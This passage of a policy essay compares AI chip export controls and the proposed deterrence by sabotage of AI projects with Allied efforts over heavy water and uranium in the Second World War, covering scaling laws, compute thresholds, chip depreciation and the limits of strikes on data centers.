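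Better algorithms are a less complete substitute for chips than graphite was for heavy water. Once the Americans had pure graphite, they could make plutonium without heavy water. A better algorithm reduces the number of chips a developer needs for a given result, but never to zero. It also helps developers with more chips, who can use it to train a still better model. Better algorithms therefore help a country with few chips reach a given level of AI ability sooner, but don't necessarily let it overtake a country with many.

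Finding those algorithms also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. A chip shortage could therefore slow the progress that is supposed to make up for it, unless the ideas come from elsewhere. Published research and open-weight models make many of these ideas available for free.

### Thresholds, stockpiles and sellers

A pile that is slightly too small, like the one at Haigerloch, does not sustain a chain reaction, so a modest loss of heavy water can make the difference between a working reactor and none. Compute has no such threshold. In an early and influential estimate of how models improve with scale, the prediction error L falls slowly as the compute C increases:

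L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Halving the compute raises the error by only about 3.5%. Small changes in this error can accompany large, sudden changes in what a model can do, so the effect on users may be bigger. Still, a developer with half the chips gets a somewhat worse model or waits longer for the same one. AI Frontiers allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might still create a threshold by giving its first owner a lasting advantage.

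The thresholds in the export rules are legal conventions. With 16-bit numbers, a data center at the November limit performs 12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations a second. In 2023 an American executive order set 10²⁶ operations as the size above which developers had to report a training run. Even at full speed without interruption, a run of that size would take the data center:

10²⁶ / (7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

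The limit is therefore far below what a leading developer would want for one training run. That margin is useful because a customer could rent from several data centers, and because running a model or training a less demanding one takes less compute. But at the H100's rate of power use, a site at the limit would draw less than a megawatt for its chips, and it would be much harder to spot than the huge clusters that make compute detectable.

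Uranium ore also keeps indefinitely. The ore in Sengier's Staten Island warehouse was as useful in 1942 as when it arrived, and the uranium that Germany seized in 1940 was still worth capturing five years later. Chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the work a chip does per dollar doubles roughly every two years, so chips from 2022 would do about a quarter as much per dollar as chips from 2026. A country therefore cannot secure its position for a decade with one large purchase, and a shipment that gets past the controls matters less each year.

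That is true only for a country trying to keep up with the leaders. If the aim is to stop someone from gaining a particular dangerous ability, old chips become more of a problem over time. If the number of chips needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a fixed set of chips could after two years train a model that would originally have needed 36 times as many. Chip controls can therefore delay such an ability more easily than prevent it.

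The American government bought the Congo's ore while almost nobody outside the atomic projects knew what it was worth. The uses of AI chips, by contrast, are widely known. The United States publishes its restrictions on them and invites comments, so China can plan accordingly. The restrictions could hardly be kept secret, since thousands of companies have to know the rules to follow them. Sastry and colleagues note that the controls also give other countries a reason to build a supply chain without American technology.

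The sellers' interests also differ. Sengier wanted to sell his ore to the Americans and had no other large customer. After 1944 the Combined Development Trust kept buying Congo ore partly to keep it from others, so the mine's owners profited from the policy. Under an export ban, Nvidia loses Chinese revenue unless another customer buys the chips, so it has good reason to lobby for looser rules. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security for years. The January rule is a compromise with this commercial interest. Buying up the chips instead of restricting their export would cost far more than buying the ore did, and manufacturers would respond by making more.

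### Sabotage of AI projects

Some proposals go beyond withholding chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", which they name after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. Each country would hold back because it knew this. Hatz notes that the strategy also includes strengthening American competitiveness and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

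The attacks on Vemork give this idea some support. The American bombing barely damaged the heavy-water cells, but the Germans did not restart them because they feared more raids would harm the plant's more valuable products. Data centers do valuable work besides training the most advanced models, so their owners might be similarly reluctant to put them at risk.

In other respects Vemork is a poor precedent. The Allies were already at war with Germany and lost nothing diplomatically by attacking. They also wanted to destroy the heavy water, not to use the threat of an attack to make Germany give up its project. A strike on a data center in peacetime could start a war between nuclear powers. Hatz's review includes a proposal by Baum and colleagues (2022) for countries to protect their AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks it. Believable threats of retaliation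 would make threats of sabotage less credible.

It would also be hard to decide when to attack an AI project. The Allies could compare Vemork's output with an estimate of how much heavy water a pile needed. If the value of AI rises gradually, as AI Frontiers argues, no comparable amount of compute or level of ability clearly marks the point at which a project becomes intolerable. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability means. Deterrence by sabotage needs a similar shared understanding, because a country can avoid provoking an attack only if it knows what would provoke one.

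Poor intelligence would make mistakes likely. The Allies kept attacking Norwegian heavy water for more than a year after Germany had given up on building a bomb during the war, and the attacks killed civilians. A government watching a foreign data center could see its size and estimate its power supply, but would need spies or inspectors to learn what was running there. Without them, it might destroy a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

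Even a successful attack on AI chips might come too late, because destroying the chips that trained a model would not affect copies of its weights stored elsewhere, and the owner could run those copies on far fewer chips. The heavy water that leaked from the *Hydro*'s barrels into Lake Tinn, by contrast, was lost, and replacing it would have taken months of production.
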